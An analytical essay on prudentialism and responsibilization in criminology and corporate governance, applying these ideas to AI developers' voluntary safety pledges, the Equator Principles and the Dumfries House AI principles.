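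Householders are now expected to fit locks, mark and insure their belongings, learn to recognise suspicious people, stay away from places with a lot of crime, and perhaps join a neighbourhood watch. Insurance agents, who once collected premiums and offered reassurance, now also advise on local crime rates and how to secure a house. O'Malley stresses that householders are supposed to become skilled and knowledgeable about crime, not just pay for protection that the police used to supply.

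The police, meanwhile, stop promising to keep everyone safe by themselves. They present themselves as partners, hand out leaflets, comment on the design of new homes and certify alarm systems. Rose notes that the message goes to firms and neighbourhoods as well as individuals, none of which can any longer leave crime control to an all-powerful state. The criminologist David Garland calls this a responsibilization strategy. Police still patrol and make arrests, but what citizens can expect of them has changed, and so has how people regard a victim who took no precautions.

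Crime maps are an example of this pressure. Cauchie and Chantraine describe online maps that show North Americans which nearby streets are dangerous. People are still free to walk there, but once the information is available, a person who is robbed on a marked street will find it hard to justify having gone there. Some people cannot act on the information, because they live on a marked street or can't afford to move. Cauchie and Chantraine add that where people lack the will or the ability to manage their own risks, prudence calls for someone to neutralise them.

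Situational crime prevention also changes how the offender is understood. Earlier penal experts looked for the causes of crime in poverty, upbringing or psychological damage, and tried to treat them. Situational prevention assumes a reasoning person who weighs the likely gain against the effort and the chance of getting caught. Locks make sense against such a person, and so do longer sentences, since someone who freely chose to steal has no excuse. This helps explain why governments that promoted crime prevention also expanded punishment, which looks contradictory if one thinks of risk as a gentle alternative to discipline.

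Risk techniques didn't have to develop this way. O'Malley (2008) argues that neoliberalism made risk in criminal justice individualistic and focused on victims, but he also points to programmes that assess prisoners' risks to offer them therapy, where there is evidence that the therapy reduces crime.

Even in this case, one person's prudence can affect others. If the critics are right about displacement, a burglar who meets a good lock may try the house next door. Rose describes a similar effect on a larger scale, where guarded shopping centres and gated estates make the unguarded streets around them seem more dangerous. Householders still have a strong reason to fit locks, because their own belongings are at stake, but an actor who mainly endangers other people may have no similar reason to take precautions.

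### Four conditions

A full case of prudentialism meets four conditions. The actor bears the loss if the hazard occurs, authorities expect the actor to foresee the hazard, the actor pays for the protection, and some collective provision that used to cover or prevent the loss recedes. The table applies these conditions to four actors.

| Actor | Who bears the loss | Who has to foresee it | Who pays for protection | What collective provision recedes |
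|---|---|---|---|---|
| Householder fitting locks | The householder, apart from what insurance covers | The householder, with advice from police and insurers | The householder | The promise of general police protection |
| Worker buying a private pension | The worker, if the fund does badly or the money runs out | The worker, with advice from sellers | The worker | A state pension, or an employer's pension with a guaranteed income |
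| Factory polluting a river | Mainly people downstream | The factory, if anyone insists | The factory, or a public that cleans the water | Public inspection or treatment, if the government cuts it |
| Developer of an advanced AI model | Mainly the public | The developer, often by its own promise | The developer | Possibly regulation that governments would otherwise have made |

The householder and the worker meet all four conditions, but the worker's position is harder than it looks. Unlike a householder whose lock breaks, a worker may not discover for forty years that a pension has fallen short. The worker also depends on companies that the government does not run. Mcfall mentions the near collapse of the Equitable, a British insurer with a long history of excessive caution, and the new term "mis-selling" for the sale of unsuitable investments. A government can treat people as prudent and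 well informed even when they are not.

There is still a serious argument for giving the worker this responsibility. Aeon's *Why governments and business like to offload risk to individuals* quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought that anyone free to choose must bear the risk of the choice. On this view, a worker who picks the fund should take its losses as well as its gains, and will probably pick more carefully, though Knight doubted that kind of reasoning. American business groups go further and call such transfers of responsibility "empowering", which is less convincing for a worker who has little to invest.

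Hayek's argument works against the factory. The owners choose how much waste to discharge, but people downstream, who have no say, bear most of the risk. The owners face a hazard only to the extent that the harm comes back to them, for instance through damages, fines, lost customers or dirty water in their own pipes. If it doesn't, telling them to manage their own hazards gives them no reason to stop discharging waste.

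An AI developer faces some hazards much as a householder does, such as the theft of its models or a fire in a data centre. But if one of its models helped somebody to start an epidemic, most of the losses would fall on people who had never dealt with the company. The 2026 White House accord, which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, seems similar to advising householders to fit better locks, except that a developer who ignores the accord may mostly put other people's property or lives at risk.

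### How much of the harm returns to the firm

An invented case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a developer's new model has a 1% chance of causing 10 trillion dollars of harm. The firm is worth 1 trillion dollars, so it can lose no more than that. A safeguard costing 30 billion dollars would eliminate the hazard.

The safeguard costs 30 billion and prevents an expected loss to society of 0.01 × 10 trillion, or 100 billion, so society comes out 70 billion ahead. The firm's own expected loss falls by only 0.01 × 1 trillion, or 10 billion, so buying the safeguard would leave it 20 billion worse off. A firm that looks only at its own expected losses will therefore go without the safeguard, even if it is careful and well informed. It has managed its own hazard correctly, but other people bear the remaining 90 billion in expected losses.

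The gap also depends on how likely the disaster is. Society should want the safeguard whenever the chance exceeds 0.3%, since 0.003 × 10 trillion is 30 billion, but the firm gains from it only when the chance exceeds 3%. Between those figures, the firm's interest conflicts with the public's. For an unprecedented disaster, nobody has the records to tell whether the true figure is 0.2%, 1% or 5%, and a firm that would rather not spend 30 billion has a reason to believe the lower estimates.

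Smaller harms need not create this problem. If the model had a 1% chance of causing 500 billion dollars of harm, and courts reliably made the firm pay for all of it, the expected loss would be 5 billion dollars for both the firm and society. Prudence would then work fairly well. The problem comes from the part of a loss that exceeds the firm's assets. Lawyers call a defendant in this position "judgment-proof", because a court can order it to pay but cannot collect.

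A defender of voluntary safety can reply that firms care about more than the balance sheet after a disaster, because they have reputations, can face liability, and employ people with consciences. All of these may narrow the gap, in different ways.

Liability affects the developer's decision only up to the limit of its wealth. Without liability, the developer might lose only 200 billion dollars in business after the disaster, so the safeguard would save it an expected 2 billion. A strict liability rule could raise that saving to 10 billion, but even damages of 10 trillion would not raise it further, because the developer could not pay them. At a 1% chance of disaster, the developer would need to have 3 trillion dollars to lose for liability alone to make the safeguard worthwhile.

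Reputation and conscience can influence a firm before anything has gone wrong. Suppose customers and engineers learn that the firm has skipped the safeguard, and enough of them leave to cost it 20 billion. The firm loses that money whether or not the disaster happens, so the 20 billion isn't multiplied by 1%. Adding the 10 billion of expected losses brings the cost of skipping the safeguard to 30 billion, and the firm breaks even. An engineer's concern also isn't limited by the firm's net worth. She may care about all 10 trillion dollars of harm, and about the people who would suffer it.

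This reply fits the theory. Rose uses "ethopolitics" for attempts to govern people through honour, shame and their obligations to others, and describes how a responsible employer should expect to feel guilty after failing to protect employees. Authorities who rely on a developer's conscience are using a recognised technique of government. But the technique works only if customers and staff find out about the missing safeguard, believe that it matters, and have somewhere better to go. Leaving may achieve little if every rival has skipped the safeguard too.

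So one can call the AI developer's position prudentialist to the extent that the firm itself bears a loss when it harms others. In the example, the firm bears a tenth of the harm, plus whatever customers and staff add. The rest of its duty is to protect other people, which the older law of negligence describes more naturally than a comparison with an insurance policy or a lock.

### Technoprudentialism

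A similar word has appeared in AI policy with a very different meaning. *Technoprudentialism* (2023), from the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, proposes that international institutions identify and reduce the systemic risks of AI and other new technologies before they threaten global stability, without stifling innovation. The proposal follows the example of the Financial Stability Board, the Bank for International Settlements and the International Monetary Fund, which do this work for finance.

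Financial regulators call the approach "macroprudential" because it aims to protect the financial system as a whole. A bank can act prudently for itself and still endanger other banks. If it rushes to sell assets to protect its balance sheet, their price falls, and other banks that hold the same assets have to sell too. Macroprudential regulation deals with this kind of spillover, which also explains the gap between the firm's 10 billion and society's 100 billion in the example. It is nearly the reverse of O'Malley's prudentialism, because collective bodies take over the job of foreseeing harm that no single actor has enough reason to prevent.

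The two ideas overlap a little. Eurasia Group wants private companies to take part alongside regulators, partly because it thinks technology companies are already in control. Much would depend on whether the new institutions could make a firm buy the $30 billion safeguard. The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over banks and relies on its members to put its standards into national rules.

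Eurasia Group also hopes that technoprudential bodies would largely avoid political conflict, as it believes financial ones do, because everyone regards stability as too important a public good to fight over. O'Malley's history gives some reason to doubt this. Social insurance once looked like a technical solution that had reduced political conflict, but it began to decline when neoliberals decided that it made people dependent.

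## Responsibilization, and the argument about AI developers

A developer whose AI model could harm strangers fits awkwardly under prudentialism, because most of the hazard falls on other people. Responsibilization is a wider idea, in which a government gets others to accept a public task as their own duty and can ask them to protect themselves, their customers or people they will never meet. The criminologist David Garland used the idea to explain changes in British crime control, and the sociologist Ronen Shamir extended it to corporations.

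### A promise the state could not keep

In a 1964 white paper, *The War Against Crime*, the British government admitted that crime was rising but had no doubt that good policing, penal measures and research would eventually bring it down. In *The Limits of the Sovereign State*, Garland (1996) describes how this confidence faded. Crime rates stayed high, and the Home Office's own studies cast doubt on prisons and probation. From the mid-1980s, ministers and chief constables regularly admitted in print that government agencies could not control crime alone.

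This was an awkward admission, because the state had promised its citizens protection from crime. As late as 1994 the prime minister, John Major, spoke of "the guarantee of law and order". Garland thinks governments alternated between adapting to the problem and denying it, and that they usually denied it by punishing offenders more harshly.

One way of adapting was to get other people to act. In 1980 the criminologist Mike Hough and colleagues proposed that officials first identify the people or organisations able to reduce opportunities for crime, then ask whether these had a responsibility to do so and whether anyone could enforce it. The next step was to persuade them. The government ran publicity campaigns, urged car manufacturers to build more secure cars, and showed city-centre firms figures on how the fear of crime hurt their trade. It also set up the Safer Cities schemes and organisations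 such as Crime Concern to bring public and private partners together.

Hough and colleagues suggested that the government could threaten to make shops pay for prosecuting shoplifters, which would give shopkeepers a good reason to watch their shelves. In *Neoliberal governance and ‘responsibilization’ of agents*, Pyysiäinen, Halpin and Guilfoyle complain that research on governmentality has explained shifts of responsibility mainly by an appeal to people's freedom. The shoplifting proposal supports their criticism, since it relies on a financial threat.

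Two other researchers of the time, Engstad and Evans, doubted that persuasion would be enough. They thought it very unlikely that a company would readily admit that its property was straining police resources and accept a duty to address the problem. In their view, many crime control efforts had failed because nobody could make sure that the people involved accepted their responsibilities and carried them out.

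Garland argues that responsibilization does not simply off-load the state's work. The police, courts and prisons kept all their old functions and grew, while central government also began coordinating everyone else. He argues that where the strategy succeeds, the state becomes more powerful, although citizens become less inclined to see it as their main protector. He also notes that politicians' commitment to Neighbourhood Watch far exceeded its success in preventing crime. So a government may favour responsibilization for reasons that have little to do with whether it works.

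On this account, responsibilizing people takes a lot of effort. A president who only tells AI companies to police themselves does less than the officials Garland described.

### Companies with a conscience

Shamir (2008), in *Corporate Social Responsibility*, begins with an older division of labour in which a nineteenth-century factory owner could pursue profit without worrying much about the wider damage, because that was the job of governments, and later of the welfare state. Neoliberals broke down this division when they brought market methods into government, which also came to rely more on guidelines and codes of conduct and less on commands. Shamir calls the result a "market of authorities", in which a ministry is one of many suppliers of rules, alongside trade associations, rating agencies and charities.

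Shamir's main point is that once governments behave rather like companies, it also seems natural to expect companies to take on some of the duties of governments. Campaigners began to press corporations as hard as they had once pressed only ministers.

Demands of this kind assume that a corporation can have something like a conscience. Shamir defines responsibilization as "expecting and assuming various social actors to have reflexive moral capacities". A responsible actor in this sense not only complies with rules but also cares about its duty and applies certain values without coercion. Shamir is interested in what happens when everyone treats corporations as if they had these capacities, and doesn't argue that they do.

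Companies then need a reason to behave well, and the usual one is the "business case", the claim that doing good is good for business. Shamir thinks this changes the moral claims themselves. Managers relabel a consumer boycott as "novel consumer expectations" and a defence against an accusation as "reputation risk management". And if good behaviour is profitable, companies can argue that nobody needs to compel it. When the European Union consulted on corporate social responsibility in 2002, companies including Cadbury, Siemens and General Motors objected to regulation, arguing for example that it would "stifle innovation". Shamir concludes that the business case acts as "a buffer against national and international social regulation".

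*Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) makes a business case for AI, arguing that companies under enough market pressure will keep reducing the risks of their systems voluntarily. It also claims, more cautiously, that self-regulation sometimes works, especially where ordinary users can see the improvement and the public wants it. This probably holds for a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but it is much less reassuring about a rare catastrophe, because customers can't see that a company has made one slightly less likely.

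### The Equator Principles

Shamir's case study is a set of rules that banks wrote for their own project finance. In project finance, a bank lends money for something like a dam or a mine and relies on the project's revenue for repayment. Such projects can displace whole communities, and by 2002 campaigners were pressuring the lenders. IJGlobal's *Drawing the line* (2003) reports that this pressure almost jeopardised the financing of some projects, including the BTC oil pipeline.

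In October 2002 the Dutch bank ABN AMRO asked Peter Woicke to convene a meeting of banks. Woicke ran the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank arm that invests in private business. ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB led the work. The banks decided to build on guidelines that the IFC had used for about 12 years, and Citigroup took the proposals to campaign groups in Amsterdam and Washington. In April 2003, 17 banks met in Düsseldorf to draft the text and invited six of the IFC's environmental staff. On June 4, ten banks announced that they were adopting it.

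As IFC (2003) described the scheme, a bank would sort every project costing at least $50 million into category A, B or C, for high, medium or low risk. For category A and B projects, the borrower had to assess the likely harm, including pollution, involuntary resettlement and effects on indigenous peoples. After consulting local people, borrowers with category A projects, and some with category B projects, had to write a plan for reducing and monitoring the damage. The bank promised to lend only to borrowers who convinced it that they were able and willing to comply.

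A revision in 2006 lowered the threshold to $10 million. By then borrowers also had to submit their assessments to independent review and give affected people a way to bring grievances, and banks had to publish reports on their own conduct. The scheme had unusual reach because the banks regulated their borrowers as well as themselves. Shamir counts 51 signatories in 2007, which together oversaw more than 80% of the market for projects of $50 million or more.

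The principles included no penalties for banks that ignored them. Woicke told IJGlobal that "the public arena will be the judge", though he thought the banks would eventually need some kind of auditor. Citigroup preferred to publish a summary of its own record. The revised text stated that the principles gave no one any rights and created no liability to anyone, so a farmer who lost his land to a dam could not use them to sue the bank.

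BankTrack, an umbrella organisation of campaign groups, criticised the principles for covering only one kind of lending and ruling out no activity or country entirely. It also said that banks disclosed too little for outsiders to check what they did. It wanted more disclosure, independent checks on compliance, and a channel for complaints, such as an ombudsman. Shamir notices that all of these are demands for the banks to regulate better. Even the critics now accepted that banks had a duty to act as regulators, and they no longer demanded that a public authority restrain the market from outside.

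This is a shrewd point about how people argued, but weaker evidence that the principles prevented binding rules. Shamir names no law that a legislature abandoned because of them, and the companies' arguments against regulation come from the European consultation, which took place before the Düsseldorf meeting. BankTrack may have turned to the banks simply because they were more likely to listen than the governments that wanted the dams.

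One rule even let public regulation replace the private kind. For projects in rich countries, a bank could accept national law in place of the IFC's detailed standards, on the grounds that those countries already regulated well enough. In poorer countries, the principles covered a gap in government regulation, though they may also have reduced the pressure on governments to fill it.

Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* still lists 126 financial institutions in 2026, and those active in this kind of finance must report every year. But a bank can resign from the scheme, which it could not do with a banking statute. Jessop, Binnie and Kerber (2024), in *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*, reported that four of the biggest American banks had left, and that the banks said the principles would continue to inform their work. Citi, one of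 the four, had helped to lead the drafting. According to Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*, the banks left after changes to the organisation's governance and its rules for signatories.

### Deregulation, delegation, liability and accountability

*Turning the tide or surfing the wave?* uses the philosopher Nicole Vincent's description of responsibility as "a syndrome of concepts". Responsibilization is similarly easy to confuse with related concepts.

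Deregulation removes public rules or blocks new ones, and need not give anyone a new duty. For example, the Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on further AI regulation by American states. Ericson, Carli and colleagues cite this proposal in *AI Policy for Whom?* as an attempt to hold back AI law. The moratorium would not have required AI companies to do anything.

In delegation, an authority gives a task to another body and keeps the right to supervise it. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that independent private regulators oversee AI companies while the government oversees the regulators. The private regulators would work on the government's terms, and they wouldn't need to feel any moral duty to make AI safe as long as they did the job.

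Legal liability makes someone pay for damage, whether or not they accepted responsibility for preventing it. The owner of a collapsed dam may have to compensate the farmers downstream while insisting that the collapse was not its fault. Liability can also influence conduct in advance, as the Gloucester crankshaft case showed, but the dam's owner then takes care because a court might order it to pay damages.

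Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who is entitled to ask. Garland mentions the performance indicators that British governments introduced for the police. A police force that reports its results against these indicators becomes more accountable without taking on a new responsibility, since catching burglars was already its job. Responsibilization can also reduce accountability. Offe, in *Shared social responsibility*, argues that when public and private partners make policy together, it becomes harder to tell who made a decision and what resulted from it.

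Real arrangements often combine several of these. The Joint Commitment looks like responsibilization because it makes safety each company's own job. Its outside audits also add some accountability, though it matters a good deal who the auditors report to.

### Is the concept too broad?

Critics might say that the concept of responsibilization fits any duty. Ericson and colleagues' more general argument about neoliberalism has a similar problem. They argue that the European Union's AI Act, a binding law with fines, legitimises a model in which corporations regulate themselves. They also argue that deciding not to regulate is a legal choice, and that leaving markets alone favours dominant firms. They have a point about the Act, which leaves much of the work of managing and documenting risk to companies. But an argument that finds the same pattern in a strict law, a weak law and no law at all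 cannot be disproved.

The definition of responsibilization is broad because it includes tasks that public authority "could perform", and a modern state could perform almost any task. For example, it could feed everyone's children, but parents who cook dinner are not carrying out government policy. The concept is more useful if we require evidence that some authority assigned the duty and had a realistic alternative, such as doing the job itself or making a binding rule.

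The anthropologists Susanna Trnka and Catherine Trundle raise a different objection in their edited book *Competing Responsibilities* (2017), which is that people have many responsibilities that did not come from the state, such as those to relatives or patients, and may value them. In *Responsibility and its derivatives*, a review of the book, Lenhard (2021) identifies its central question as "who is held responsible by whom for what". In one chapter, Trnka asks this about air pollution in the Czech Republic, where the state, the steel industry or the citizens who might protest could be held responsible. Lenhard thinks the book shows that not all responsibility is neoliberal. But he finds that its chapter on HIV resembles the older studies that the editors criticise, and he wonders whether responsibility can also be a good thing, for instance when it comes with rights, as it does for voters.

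*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* uses "responsibilisation" to mean facing a hard moral choice and accepting responsibility for it. This meaning does not involve government.

This objection matters for AI because people who build AI systems sometimes take on duties that nobody in government gave them. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026), an interview study of responsible AI in practice, includes a participant who built a platform that collected information directly from workers and paid them for it. It would be odd to explain this as a technique of government without some sign that officials had encouraged or used it. But a duty that people hold willingly can still be useful to a government. People already wanted to look after their neighbours when the British government offered expert support to Neighbourhood Watch. And people who accept a duty may still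 object when politicians treat their acceptance as a reason for the state to do less.

### Powerful volunteers

The most serious objection to applying responsibilization to AI developers is that the concept was devised for people such as welfare claimants and householders, who have little say in what the state asks of them. An AI company has money, lobbyists and expertise that the government lacks, and often writes its safety policy without being told to. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) draws on international political economy theory, according to which states often have reason to rely on powerful corporations instead of constraining them. This raises the question of whether the state is governing AI companies or being governed by them.

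The objection is somewhat inaccurate about the history. The targets of responsibilization that Garland described included car manufacturers, insurers and retail firms, and the Home Office could not simply tell them what to do either.

Shamir would probably add that his theory leads us to expect both power and volunteering. Banks became regulators because they had the power to stop a dam by refusing the developer a loan. Responsibilization presupposes an autonomous, enterprising actor that applies its values without coercion, so an eager volunteer is a sign that it has worked. Volunteering also benefits the company, which can point to its own good conduct whenever somebody proposes a law.

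This reply shows that the concept can apply to powerful firms, but governments play almost no part in the example. Campaigners supplied the pressure for the Equator Principles, and a bank asked for the first meeting. The nearest thing to a public authority was the IFC, which belongs to its member governments and provided the model guidelines and a good deal of advice. Woicke said campaigners had earlier told him to "go and preach on Wall Street" about the guidelines, so perhaps the IFC did some steering. But no national government seems to have used the banks to carry out a policy. Shamir can accept this, because he thinks responsibilization flows "in all directions", including from campaigners to companies. Anyone who claims that governments are responsibilizing AI developers, though, has to show that a government is involved.

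### The argument and its tests

The case for reading AI principles, company policies and pledges as responsibilization in place of regulation needs four premises:

1. The documents make developers the ones who must foresee and manage the hazard.
2. Public authority uses this assignment as a way of governing.
3. The assignment replaces public regulation that would otherwise exist or be stricter.
4. No rival explanation fits better.

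Each of the three premises can be false while the others are true. The first two describe responsibilization. The third is the substitution claim, which Garland's account does not need, because the police and courts he describes kept growing. If companies wrote safety policies on their own initiative to head off a bill, the first and third premises could be true and the second false.

One can test the first premise mostly by reading the documents. It fails if they put the duty somewhere else. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, a technology developer argues that it is "always on the applicator of that technology" to question the ethics of its use, because the builder cannot know what the uses will be. A company policy based on this view would shift responsibility for the hazard to customers. A policy would also count against the premise if it left a public agency to decide whether a model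 was too dangerous to release, or if it was so vague that nobody could tell who had to do what.

The second premise depends more on what officials do than on what the documents contain. Garland's officials chose their targets, ran campaigns, founded organisations and considered threats. The equivalent for AI would be officials who ask for particular commitments, check whether companies have kept them, or make government contracts depend on them. The premise would be doubtful if companies had written their policies before any official took an interest and officials had then ignored them, or if the companies had drafted a pledge for their own purposes and the government had provided little more than a venue. A broken pledge doesn't count against the premise, which requires only that governments try to steer companies. Engstad and Evans were describing governments that tried to steer people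 and failed.

It would be good evidence for the third premise if legislators had dropped or weakened a bill and given the companies' promises as their reason. Evidence that no binding rule ever had a realistic chance of being adopted would count against it, since the promises would have had nothing to replace.

Evidence that voluntary policies had helped bring about law would also count against the premise. In an example from outside AI, *Responsibilization of Business and the Informational Ethics of ESG* (2025) argues that environmental, social and governance reporting under European Union rules places "greater and more obligatory demands" on companies than earlier ideas of corporate responsibility did. But law coming after a voluntary stage doesn't show that the voluntary stage helped, because the law might have come sooner without it. The existence of an AI law wouldn't refute the premise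 either, since that law might have been stricter if companies had promised less. Under enforced self-regulation, the law makes firms write their own rules and a public body can punish breaches, so developers keep the duty and are also regulated.

The fourth premise requires a comparison with other explanations, several of which are good. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* observes that many self-regulatory efforts are attempts to ward off government regulation. If this explains AI companies' policies, the companies should make more promises when a bill is advancing and weaken them once it has failed. A cruder version of this explanation is ethics washing, in which companies adopt principles mainly for show.

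Another possibility is that companies want to be more careful but can't afford to do it alone. Offe points out in *Social Responsibility* that when sharing a responsibility is costly, everybody may wait for everybody else to act. A joint pledge is one way to avoid this. When banks revised the Equator Principles, an ABN AMRO board member told IFC that he wanted more banks to join "to establish a more level playing field". AI companies in this position should welcome a law that also binds their rivals. Without one, they will probably retreat from a promise when a competitor does.

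Reis's explanation is that governments are lenient with companies they depend on. A government that counts on AI companies to keep it ahead of a foreign rival may leave them alone without having any view about their moral responsibilities. If so, we should expect its leniency to vary with international competition. A more ordinary explanation is that companies write the safety policies because they know their models best. If so, we should expect governments to take over more of the work as they hire people who can do it.

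These explanations overlap, since a government can depend on a company while also responsibilizing it. A rival explanation therefore has to be more than plausible. It should explain something that responsibilization doesn't, such as why a company weakened its policy in a particular month, and leave little for responsibilization to explain. The strongest support for the responsibilization reading would come from cases where its rivals predict the opposite. For instance, officials might keep assigning duties and checking on them after any prospect of a law had gone, and companies might keep performing those duties even though they were burdensome and competitors had stopped.

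## AI ethics principles and the people asked to carry them out

The first premise, that the documents require developers to foresee and manage the hazard, ought to be easiest to establish for AI ethics principles, since nearly every list that companies and governments have published over about the past decade is about how people should build and use AI. But an author can name a value without saying who has to act on it. When a company accepts a duty, someone inside it still has to do the work, often someone who had no part in accepting it.

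### A decade of lists

The first wave of AI ethics principles came between about 2016 and 2020. In January 2017, researchers and executives who met at Asilomar, in California, agreed on 23 principles. Google published its own list in June 2018. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines, and a month later the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its own principles. That year, the researchers Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 such documents.

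The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* of international examples includes the Australian government's principles and the European guidelines, which both call for safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, accountability, human oversight and the wellbeing of society and the environment. The Australian list also includes contestability, which means giving people a way to challenge an outcome. Most of the other principles describe good qualities of a system or organisation without specifying who has to produce them.

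### The Dumfries House Principles

The September meeting that led to the latest list brought together King Charles and about 60 people from the technology industry, according to Eastern Eye's *King Charles joins tech giants to set out principles for human-centred AI*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential discussions among companies, government and academia, as ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports, and published the result. The King said the participants had sometimes disagreed. Because the talks were confidential, outsiders cannot tell what each company wanted to add or remove.

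Reports differ on whether the companies signed. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none of the companies formally signed, and Newsit's *Βασιλιάς Κάρολος*, a Greek account of the launch, gives this as the reason the principles do not legally bind them. It seems more likely that the companies did not sign. As evidence that the companies supported the text, royal sources said that they had helped to draft it and had attended the reception. The sources would probably have mentioned signatures if there were any.

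Breaching AI ethics principles carries no penalty, and companies don't have to report on what they do, so outsiders might never learn of a breach. Even the banks that adopted the Equator Principles must report every year.

The ten principles vary a good deal in what they require and of whom. The first, that AI is an essential engine of human progress, requires no action from anyone. Three others concern the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and education for the young and disadvantaged. A developer can help with these, but governments, employers and schools would have to do most of the work.

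Developers are directly responsible for carrying out the principle that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". The drafters want rigorous testing before deployment, and investment in ways to detect, measure and reduce risks. They also want humans to make decisions to kill, convict, or deny someone care or liberty, rather than just approve them. That duty falls mainly on armies, courts and hospitals. For the worst hazards, such as biological weapons, AI that copies itself without human help and attacks on critical systems, the drafters think red lines will require international agreement, which only states can make.

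The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes the sentence that bears most directly on the first premise: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." This is close to the old legal duty of reasonable foresight, but the Dumfries House Principles provide no court to apply it. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to decide which patients need urgent care, and sends home a woman with a rare disease based on the model's output. The developer knew that the model was weak on rare diseases and mentioned it on page 60 of a technical document, but nobody at the hospital read that far. The developer and the hospital can each sincerely believe that the other's share of the blame is larger, and there is no judge to divide it between them.

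So the first premise holds for the safety of the models themselves, but only partly for everything else. The participants also disagree about it. At the September meeting, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that safe deployment was each company's responsibility and opposed a coordinated pause. In December, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said that the deeper questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone".

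Computer scientist Stuart Russell welcomed the principles but told the BBC that companies could not keep deciding alone what happens, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026). He complained that the companies warn of existential risks from their own products while governments offer them tax breaks and data centres. On this view, developers have already said that governments should take over part of the job, and governments have not listened.

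### From the boardroom to the engineer

George Osborne, the former British chancellor who now heads OpenAI for Countries, said at the launch that those building AI "have a responsibility to ensure that safety sets the pace of progress". Taken literally, this would mean delaying a model whenever safety work fell behind. Engineers and testers are likely to be the first to notice that it has, but someone else usually decides whether to delay.

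Suppose an engineer discovers, a week before a launch, that a new model gives useful advice on growing a dangerous virus. She reports it to the company's ethics team, which recommends a delay. The head of product has promised customers a date and thinks the advice is no more dangerous than what a good library offers. The board approved the company's principles two years ago and may hear about the disagreement only afterwards or never. All of them have some responsibility for what happens, but the engineer, who knows most about the hazard, cannot stop the launch.

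Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices*, a 2025 review of the academic literature presented at the AAAI/ACM conference on AI and ethics, identifies the need for "power to act" as one of four common barriers to responsible AI. The others are the belief that technology is neutral, the culture of the organisation, and a habit of thinking about AI as a supply chain of separate modules. Thinking in modules makes it easy for somebody who builds one of them to see the harm as a problem for whoever assembles or uses the finished system. The developer in the interview study mentioned earlier who put the ethics of a technology "on the applicator" reasoned in much the same way.

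Ruster then compares the barriers with the available remedies, using a scheme that divides possible interventions into four zones: the purpose of a system, the rules and incentives around it, the processes by which people build it, and the parameters of the algorithm. The barriers appear in all four zones, but the technical remedies do not. IBM's AI Fairness 360 toolkit, for example, helps engineers find bias in datasets, but it would not help an engineer whose problem was the launch date. Ruster recommends work on design practices and organisational culture, among other things, alongside the technical tools. Because this is a review of other people's research, it is better evidence that these complaints recur than of how many companies they apply to.

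The gap between principles and practice is much older than AI ethics. Ruster cites a study by Weaver, Treviño and Cochran of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, as listed in 1994. Most had adopted cheap measures such as ethics policies and codes, but the companies differed widely in how far they put these into practice. A 2024 study by Bughin of large global firms likewise found that extensive implementation of responsible AI "remains rare" and that firms tend to over-engineer their principles. This gap needs no explanation specific to AI companies, since writing a code costs any company much less than carrying it out.

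Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, asked people in the middle of this process whom they held responsible. They interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies, for an average of 48 minutes. The participants had worked on systems such as government chatbots, self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and software that monitors financial brokers. Orr and Davis did not define ethics for them, because they wanted to learn what the practitioners meant by it.

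The practitioners assigned some of the responsibility to the powerful bodies that set the terms of a project, some to the users who decide what to do with the product, and some to AI systems that keep developing after their makers lose control of them. They kept a share for themselves but saw it as constrained, since they had the technical expertise but others had more power over the decisions. Orr and Davis describe them as mediators who look to outside authorities for guidance and then turn broad instructions into products.

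This might be an accurate account of how little power practitioners have, or a convenient way to pass on blame, and it is hard to tell which from interviews. Orr and Davis raise the possibility of "webs of deflection", in which every problem remains somebody else's. Participants often asked for anonymity because they feared professional repercussions for themselves or their organisations, which suggests that the constraints were real. The interviews predate September 2019, and a leading researcher whom several AI companies want to hire today probably has more influence than someone who built a government chatbot then.

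These findings complicate the comparison with prudentialism. The householder who expects a burglary is usually the person who buys the lock. In a company, an engineer may foresee the harm while an executive controls the money and the launch date, and neither bears most of the loss. Anyone who writes a principle making "the developer" responsible has to assume that these people will act as one person.

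### When conscience can work

It is still reasonable to want engineers who feel responsible for what they build. Gonzalez Torres argues that moral responsibilization is desirable, although governmentality scholars tend to use the word with suspicion. The idea is attractive for AI because the people who build a model often learn about a hazard before any regulator does, and no rule can cover everything they might find.

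There are good precedents too. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, announced that he did not expect to publish any more work that might do damage "in the hands of irresponsible militarists". Ruster, who recounts this, adds that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers resolved in 1970 to become a truly professional body, sensitive to the engineer's responsibility to the public. Wiener accepted responsibility in order to resist what a government might want from him, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every moral duty is a technique of government.

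But Wiener was a professor and could decide what to publish. An employee can't withhold code that the company owns, though a large group of employees may have something close to a veto. In April 2018 about 3,000 people at Google signed an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, opposing the company's work with the Pentagon on AI for drones. Google gave up the project, and the principles it published that June ruled out designing AI for weapons.

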